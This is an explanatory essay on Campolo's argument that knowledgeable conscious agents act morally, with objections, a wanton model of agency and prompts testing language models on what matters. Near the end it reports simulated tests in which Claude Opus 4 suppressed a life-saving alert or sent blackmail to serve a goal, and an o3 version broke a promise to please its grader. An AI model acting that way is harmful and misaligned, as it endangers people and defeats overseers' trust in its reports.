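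This is less of a problem for Campolo, who is predicting what agents will do and doesn't need the principle to be objectively true. But the prediction requires every well-informed agent to follow something like that principle. Campolo's definition of rational action covers only what an agent has reliably learned, and a one per cent suspicion that suffering matters isn't knowledge that pushing the button is better. Huemer also claims only that there is some reason to act. That reason may be very weak, and other reasons can outweigh it.

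People with rival views can use the argument too. Someone who thinks it may be a duty to kill for family honour could say that nihilism gives no reason against it, so even a small chance that the duty is real should decide the matter. Campolo answers that views on which experience matters deserve more confidence than views that value, say, grains of sand, because most outlooks in history, including religions, treat some experiences as good or bad. This answer works well against valuing grains of sand but is less effective against egoism, the view that only one's own experiences matter, because egoists value experience too.

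Suppose an agent sets nihilism aside and divides its remaining confidence between egoism, with share q, and an impartial view. It can gain g by doing harm h to somebody else. Egoism values the act at g and the impartial view values it at g − h, so if both views use the same scale, the overall value is:

q × g + (1 − q) × (g − h) = g − (1 − q) × h

With q at 0.9, the agent would do 10 units of harm for a gain of 2. Huemer's principle would not apply here, because it requires that there be no reason on the other side. He added this condition for cases such as a person standing in the open who worries about meteors. A meteor is just as likely to hit any other spot, so the person has no reason to move. The reply to nihilism therefore works when the agent gives up nothing by helping, as with the second button, but fails when the agent has something to gain by doing harm. Campolo does list the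 possibility that all conscious AIs become selfish as one way the claim could be "very wrong".

Finally, Campolo considers the possibility that agents with different biases never agree about what matters, however much they learn. Campolo finds this implausible because understanding why others hold their views sometimes changes one's own. Campolo also argues that an agent able to rewrite its own biases would need a reason to keep them. If it thinks they are better, it has accepted that biases can be compared. If it doesn't, it should choose based on the small chance that some are morally better. But an agent can keep its values without ranking them above anyone else's, as people do with a favourite food. If it judges a change by its present values, it may see no reason to make one.

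### Psychopaths and stamp collectors

The most obvious counterexamples are people who understand that others suffer and hurt them anyway. Campolo replies that nobody knows what such people would do with far more knowledge, and asks what would happen if the most immoral person imaginable spent a week living through the worst experiences any human has ever had. They might still act immorally, but Campolo clearly doubts it. Campolo also mentions, but does not rely on, research against the common belief that psychopaths are untreatable.

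This reply requires much more knowledge than the argument did. In the two-button case, it was enough to know from experience what suffering feels like and to understand that others can feel it too. Psychopaths seem to meet both conditions. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, the philosopher Semler (2025) reports evidence that they are good at representing other people's mental states but poor at sharing their feelings, and suggests that they may apply moral concepts correctly but lack the motivation to act on them. If so, they have the knowledge but lack the motive that Campolo expects to come with it. And if a week of agony did change someone, the cause might be trauma rather than anything they had learned.

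A commenter on the 2025 post raised a different counterexample, a machine that collects stamps. It has a perfect model of reality, works out how many stamps each sequence of outputs would produce, and picks the sequence that produces the most. It could know everything about suffering, and know that stamps have no moral importance, and still collect them.

The example illustrates the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, and added that the thesis could hold even if there were moral facts that motivate every fully rational agent.

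Campolo therefore doesn't need to deny the thesis, and replied that the stamp collector as described is possible but isn't a conscious agent. It may not even think anything is important, since it would produce stamps either way. If it were conscious in the post's sense, it would eventually ask why it was collecting stamps and whether anything was worth doing. An appendix to the post makes the same argument about a conscious machine that maximises paperclips. Such a machine must be missing some knowledge, perhaps about other minds, the chance that it is wrong about paperclips, or how to change its future behaviour.

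The reply is consistent, but it relies heavily on the definition of a conscious agent. A machine could feel pain, tell its own actions from other events, and use what it knows, but only to get stamps. It would be a conscious agent by the post's definition, but that definition alone doesn't imply that it would ever question its goal. Campolo told the commenter that if the argument is wrong, the mistake is most likely in how it divides conscious agents from everything else.

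### The weaker claim and how to test it

Campolo is not extremely confident in the main claim and offers a weaker fallback, that only some conscious agents may act morally once they know enough. These include at least some humans, who do good because they think it matters. They may do so because of a set of properties that an AI could have without being conscious. Campolo doesn't know what these properties are, but thinks the practical lesson would hardly change. Someone could build an AI that has them and then give it knowledge.

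Semler's paper, which appeared two months before Campolo's post, makes a fuller case that moral agents need not be conscious. Semler defines a moral agent roughly as something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, and argues that four necessary abilities don't require consciousness:

- **Acting intentionally** takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and people have many of these without feeling anything in particular.
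- **Having moral concepts** is possible without the matching experiences. An agent that had never felt pain could still know that those in pain want it to stop and that causing it is bad, much as a blind person can have the concept of red.
- **Responding to moral reasons** means noticing them, weighing them and changing course because of them. Feelings often help people do this, but people can also do it in a detached way.
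- **Understanding morality** means being able to follow and give explanations of why something is wrong and to apply them to new cases.

This supports the claim in Campolo's fallback that consciousness may be unnecessary. It gives less support to the idea that knowledge produces good behaviour, because a moral agent in Semler's sense can be bad. In one of Semler's examples, a nonconscious agent helps a stranger because it believes helping is right and desires to do what is right. Campolo would have to explain how an agent gets that desire from knowledge alone.

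The fallback also cannot rely on the main argument's premise that agents learn from their own experience what suffering feels like. A nonconscious AI would have to reach the same conclusion from descriptions. This route is closer to Campolo's 2021 conjecture, in which reasoning was enough without feelings, and the two-button case gives it little support.

According to Campolo, an AI that acted morally without having been given moral directives would support the claim, provided it did so for reasons related to the argument. If people built many different AIs and none ever acted morally without such directives, that would count against it. When critics point out that no AI has done this in decades of research, Campolo answers that it is too early to judge, because researchers have made little progress towards AI that is conscious or acts as conscious beings do.

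That answer makes the claim hard to refute, since a defender can always say that the AIs so far were of the wrong kind or knew too little. Evidence for the claim would also be hard to recognise. In 2025 Campolo treated language models as a clear example of AI that doesn't become moral by learning more, because a model that has had only its first stage of training will continue a discriminatory text with more discrimination, and further training can make it say almost anything. Even if a later model behaved well without that further training, it would have learned from human writing, which is full of moral instructions.

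## The 2026 account of moral agency and the tests on language models

The 2025 argument did not explain in much detail how an agent goes from being driven by its feelings to acting on its own conclusions, and it offered no evidence that any AI would reach moral conclusions. Campolo worked on both problems in 2026. On 27 April, Campolo published *Language models know what matters and the foundations of ethics better than you*, a set of conversations with language models. In a more theoretical post later that year, Campolo returned to the contrast between animals and people.

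### From wanton to moral agent

The theoretical post borrows the idea that people have preferences about their own desires from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also wish the craving didn't determine what they do. Frankfurt calls a being that has desires but no such preferences a wanton. He counts very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires as wantons.

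Campolo models a wanton as a bundle of forces, such as reflexes, habits and emotions. In any situation, each force has a number for each available action, which measures how strongly the force pushes towards that action. The wanton adds up the numbers for each action and takes the action with the highest total. One of the forces is the wanton's sense of what is worth doing, which reasoning can change.

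Campolo's example is a mammal searching a maze for food. It is very hungry and a little thirsty, and it comes across some water. With invented numbers, its choice might look like this:

| Force | Search for food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 5 | 0 |
| Thirst | 0 | 2 |
| What seems worth doing | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 8 |

The animal stops to drink, although its hunger is stronger than its thirst. Without reasoning, the totals would be 5 and 2, and the animal would keep searching. Without hunger or without thirst, it would still drink. Reasoning is the only force whose absence would have changed the action, which is roughly what Campolo means by an agent being moved mainly by reasoning.

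The 2023 account described values competing with other drives but not what decides the outcome. The new model specifies what decides it, but explains little until someone can say where the model's numbers come from, and Campolo doesn't yet have a formal account of how reasoning produces them.

In this model, Campolo also moves the line between animals and people. In 2023 Campolo thought animal behaviour could be explained without reflection. Here even a mammal in a maze has some sense of which path is better, informed by a simple form of reasoning without language. Some agents differ because their reasoning becomes general enough to apply to abstract topics, including reasoning itself. This fits the chimpanzee experiments better than the 2023 version did. It also makes the shopping list example less awkward, because working out what to buy no longer has to be something only people do.

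Campolo argues that an agent of this kind will eventually notice that different forces push it in different directions, and that it would sometimes act differently if it reasoned differently. It will then ask whether it could be wrong about what is worth doing, and whether acting on such judgements is worth doing. To answer these questions, it uses habits of thought it learned on ordinary problems, such as noticing uncertainty and estimating how far it is from an answer.

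Campolo expects the agent to come to prefer being moved by reasoning, and describes two ways this could happen. The agent may see that some methods of working out what is worth doing are more reliable than others, and that a stray impulse affects its actions much as bad reasoning would. Or it may consider that extreme suffering could be bad in itself. If it is, the agent should find out reliably what is valuable and act on that; if nothing is valuable in itself, it hardly matters which force moves it. This argument applies the 2025 reply to nihilism to a choice between forces. By either route, the agent comes to care what moves it and is no longer a wanton.

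This is somewhat circular, since the verdict that reasoning should win comes from reasoning. Campolo doesn't present the steps as proofs and expects only that the alternatives will seem less sensible to the agent. Another problem is that preferring a force doesn't make it stronger. Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who hates his craving and takes the drug anyway. In the table, a craving that added 10 to searching would keep the animal searching, whichever force it preferred to be moved by. The model needs some way for the preference to change the numbers, just as the 2023 free agent needed a mechanism to overwrite old habits.

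The moral part of the conclusion comes from Campolo's assumption that agents of this kind, once they know enough and have reasoned enough, agree that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the things most worth doing. Campolo doesn't argue for this in the post, but refers readers to the earlier arguments and the language-model tests. Without the assumption, an agent that collects stamps on impulse could go through the same steps and end up collecting them as a matter of principle.

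Campolo argues that the assumption is worth exploring even if it is uncertain, because it could suggest designs for moral AI that nobody would otherwise consider. Campolo adds that the process seems to describe some real people, especially moral philosophers. That may well be true, but those people also had empathy and a moral upbringing, so their example can't show what reasoning would do by itself.

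### What the language models answered

The tests published in April, about 20 to 30 prompts and answers, are the only experimental evidence Campolo offers for that assumption. Campolo questioned Perplexity Deep Research and Grok 4 Expert in August and September 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro Thinking, Olmo 3 32B Think and Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition in December. Dolphin Mistral has few ethical restrictions and will explain how to build a bomb. In April 2026 Campolo added a few answers from a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Uncensored.

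Most of the prompts asked the model to reason rationally and impartially from evidence before saying whether anything matters. Campolo reports five findings:

- The models tended to say that some things do matter and are worth doing something about.
- They based this on suffering, wellbeing and consciousness, even when they first had to argue both for and against the view that nothing matters. The order of the arguments didn't seem to explain the result.
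- They sometimes gave similar answers to shorter prompts that didn't ask for careful reasoning, such as one that asked for the perspective of an observer of the universe.
- A blunt "Does anything matter?" tended to produce nihilistic or existentialist answers instead.
- When asked to argue for nihilism, they did so at length.

In the example Campolo considers most important, Gemini 3 wrote a prompt for impartial moral reasoning, which Campolo then gave back to it. The model rejected nihilism with a wager much like Campolo's and concluded that the quality of conscious experience is what matters, with the worst suffering as the priority. When Campolo told it to adopt this aim and asked for personal advice, it recommended a plant-based diet, donating 1 to 10 per cent of income, and careers in fields such as AI safety.

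Campolo was impressed that a request for unbiased reasoning had led to such altruistic advice, but accepted that by this stage the model was borrowing from effective altruism. However, the prompt had already pointed towards such advice. It listed minimising suffering as a possible conclusion, allowed reasoning in the style of Pascal's wager (which recommends betting on God because of what is at stake if he exists), and included a request for a "view from nowhere", the title of Nagel's book. Campolo ran this version only once.

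### Why they might answer this way

One explanation is that companies train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, so a model might say that suffering matters simply because people prefer that answer. Campolo doubts this is the main cause, because the same models gave bleak answers to blunt questions and readily argued for nihilism. Campolo also thinks such training would favour common words like "life" and "death" over "consciousness", and points out that Dolphin Mistral gave much the same answers as the others.

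The comparison with Dolphin Mistral is useful but limited, because training a model to stop refusing requests doesn't necessarily remove its views about what matters, and Dolphin Mistral still learned to behave as an assistant. Campolo agrees that ruling out this explanation would require testing base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. The developers of Olmo 3 have released its base version, so the comparison is possible for that model, although it is harder to get a base model to answer questions at all.

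The prompts may also lead the models towards a particular answer. Asking for a rational and impartial thinker could favour consequentialism (the view that the right action is the one with the best results), moral realism, or the style of the forums where Campolo posts. Campolo replies that rationality could just as well suggest Kant, and that the shorter prompts produced similar answers. However, the observer of the universe is not a neutral figure, because the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used "the point of view of the universe" in the nineteenth century to argue that one person's good matters no more than another's.

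Perhaps the models give an average of published ethics. Nearly every moral theory gives suffering and wellbeing some importance, so a blend of them would too. Campolo finds this more convincing than the explanations above, but would then expect the answers to draw more on Aristotle and Kant, whose views are the most discussed. In a few trials, prompts for the average philosopher's opinion did produce answers that gave more room to virtue and justice. If this explanation is right, the models can reproduce existing ethical thought, but these prompts won't reveal what people will think decades from now.

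Campolo rejects the idea that models simply repeat whatever is most common in their training data, because their answers change so much with the wording of the prompt. But a model could imitate different kinds of writing in response to different prompts. A blunt question about whether anything matters resembles the opening of an existentialist essay, while a long request for careful reasoning resembles academic philosophy, which often discusses suffering and consciousness. Such imitation would explain all five findings even if the models worked nothing out about value.

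Campolo can't rule out that the models inherit from human writing a bias they can't notice, but doubts that any bias would be impossible to overcome. People who know they underestimate how long tasks take can correct for it, and a clever enough model might do something similar.

Campolo favours the explanation that the models reason, at least in part, about how the world works. On this account, they have learned that some beings are conscious and can feel pleasure and pain, and from this they conclude that a world of healthy and happy beings is generally better than one where the same beings are in severe pain. The models have surely learned a great deal about pain. But in 2023 people disputed the further step of concluding that one world is *better*, and a model could have learned to take that step from the many human writers who take it.

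Campolo calls the findings preliminary and says they need more research. The tests have no control condition that would separate these explanations, and nobody independent scored the answers. Campolo suggests that another model or a group of philosophers could do the scoring.

### What more controlled studies suggest

In 2026, Anthropic tested which kinds of training improve the conduct of its Claude models. It trained them on documents that fit its constitution, which states the values it wants Claude to have. It also used examples of good answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied settings. All three reduced misbehaviour in tests that tempt a model to do wrong in situations unlike those it trained on. Improving the example answers and making simple changes that added variety to the training data also helped.

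In related work, researchers trained various toy values into smaller open models and found that these values affected answers even to loosely related questions. Training on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly well outside that task. These findings don't directly explain Campolo's results, because resisting temptation is different from giving an opinion about what matters. But they show that later training can shape a model's values well beyond the examples it contains, which makes the "helpful and harmless" explanation harder to dismiss.

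An experiment closer to Campolo's, *Value alignment without moral training*, asked five models to judge a proposed practice in a fictional scenario with no legal risk, no damage to anyone's reputation and no outside observers. The models judged against the practice in 97 of 100 trials. The rate of what the author calls convergence rose from 50 per cent in the smallest model to 80 per cent in the largest. Since almost every verdict was the same, convergence presumably means something stricter than agreeing on the verdict.

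Campolo would predict the rise with capability. But a model keeps what it learned in training even when a story removes the incentives, and more capable models may also be better at recognising which answer a moral scenario calls for. The most capable model, GPT-OSS 120B, refused to engage at all. Campolo thinks the refusal is worth taking seriously, though it could easily be a product of safety training.

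### The procedure and the conversation with Claude

Campolo's next post proposed a way to avoid the problem of training. Developers would start with a base model, perhaps one whose training data included no moral philosophy or politics, and train it to solve problems that don't involve ethics. They would then ask it to make the best cases for and against the view that some things matter, reach a conclusion and suggest a change to itself. If the change seemed sensible, they would make it, and they would repeat the process until further changes made little difference.

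This would be a much better test of the 2023 idea, because a model that had seen little moral philosophy couldn't just repeat it. But removing philosophy books would still leave novels, news and ordinary conversation, which are full of people objecting to cruelty. Campolo hasn't trained such a model and has tried only the reasoning step, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had already had its moral training.

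Claude concluded that suffering really is bad, as a fact about what certain experiences are like for those who have them. It also wrote long instructions for making a language model act on this conclusion and the reasoning behind it. When asked whether there was a better option, it said that such instructions would have only a marginal effect and that changes to Anthropic's constitution would do more, though one person was unlikely to bring them about.

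Campolo then challenged anti-realists to say what mistake Claude had made. A good candidate is a gap that Claude admitted in its own answer, which did not fully explain why one being's suffering should give anyone else a reason to act. Campolo and the commenter had argued three years earlier about this same step, from "bad for someone" to "bad". Claude considered the step defensible but added no new argument for it.

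### Whether AI now chooses by reflection

In January 2023 Campolo wrote that no AI system chose its own tasks by reflecting. People now leave much more to the system. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026) explains that a person can set an end goal and some constraints and let an AI agent work out how to get there. Passengers can't specify every action a driverless taxi has to take, and the car has no time to consult anyone before it avoids an accident. This is a real increase in autonomy, but the passenger still chooses the destination, so in the terms of the 2023 post, the car changes the plan without changing its goal.

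AI agents also do things that nobody wants them to do, but this doesn't seem to be the beginning of choosing their own aims. In simulated tests, Claude Opus 4 was far more willing to stop an alert that could save someone's life than to send a blackmail message, when both served the same goal and nothing threatened the model itself. It never took the lethal action when only its own survival was at stake. A system that had thought carefully about what matters would presumably be more reluctant to let someone die than to blackmail them. The version of o3 that broke its promise when it expected the grader to approve showed no sign of having considered whether the task was worth doing.

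A model that refuses a harmful request is a better candidate, because it turns down a task for reasons that at least resemble moral ones. But its developer usually trained it to refuse. Anthropic says that values merely imposed on a model are likely to be brittle. It hopes that Claude will examine and endorse its own values, and it asks current Claude models for feedback on the framework. This is much closer to what Campolo wanted than anything the 2023 post describes, but Anthropic still writes the framework and runs the training.

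Models have also become good enough at moral reasoning to interest philosophers. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a moral and political philosopher treats their progress as a real technical accomplishment and argues that this competence matters for alignment. But a model can reason well about ethics when asked and still never use that reasoning to decide what to do.

Campolo's tests show the same separation between reflection and action. Campolo asked the models to reflect on what matters, read their answers, and decided whether to use them in later prompts. The main point of the 2023 claim therefore still holds for these systems, since a person connects the reflection to the action. The proposed procedure would let the model suggest changes to itself, but people would still approve each one. Campolo describes the result as a moral adviser that talks to users rather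 than an agent that chooses its own tasks.
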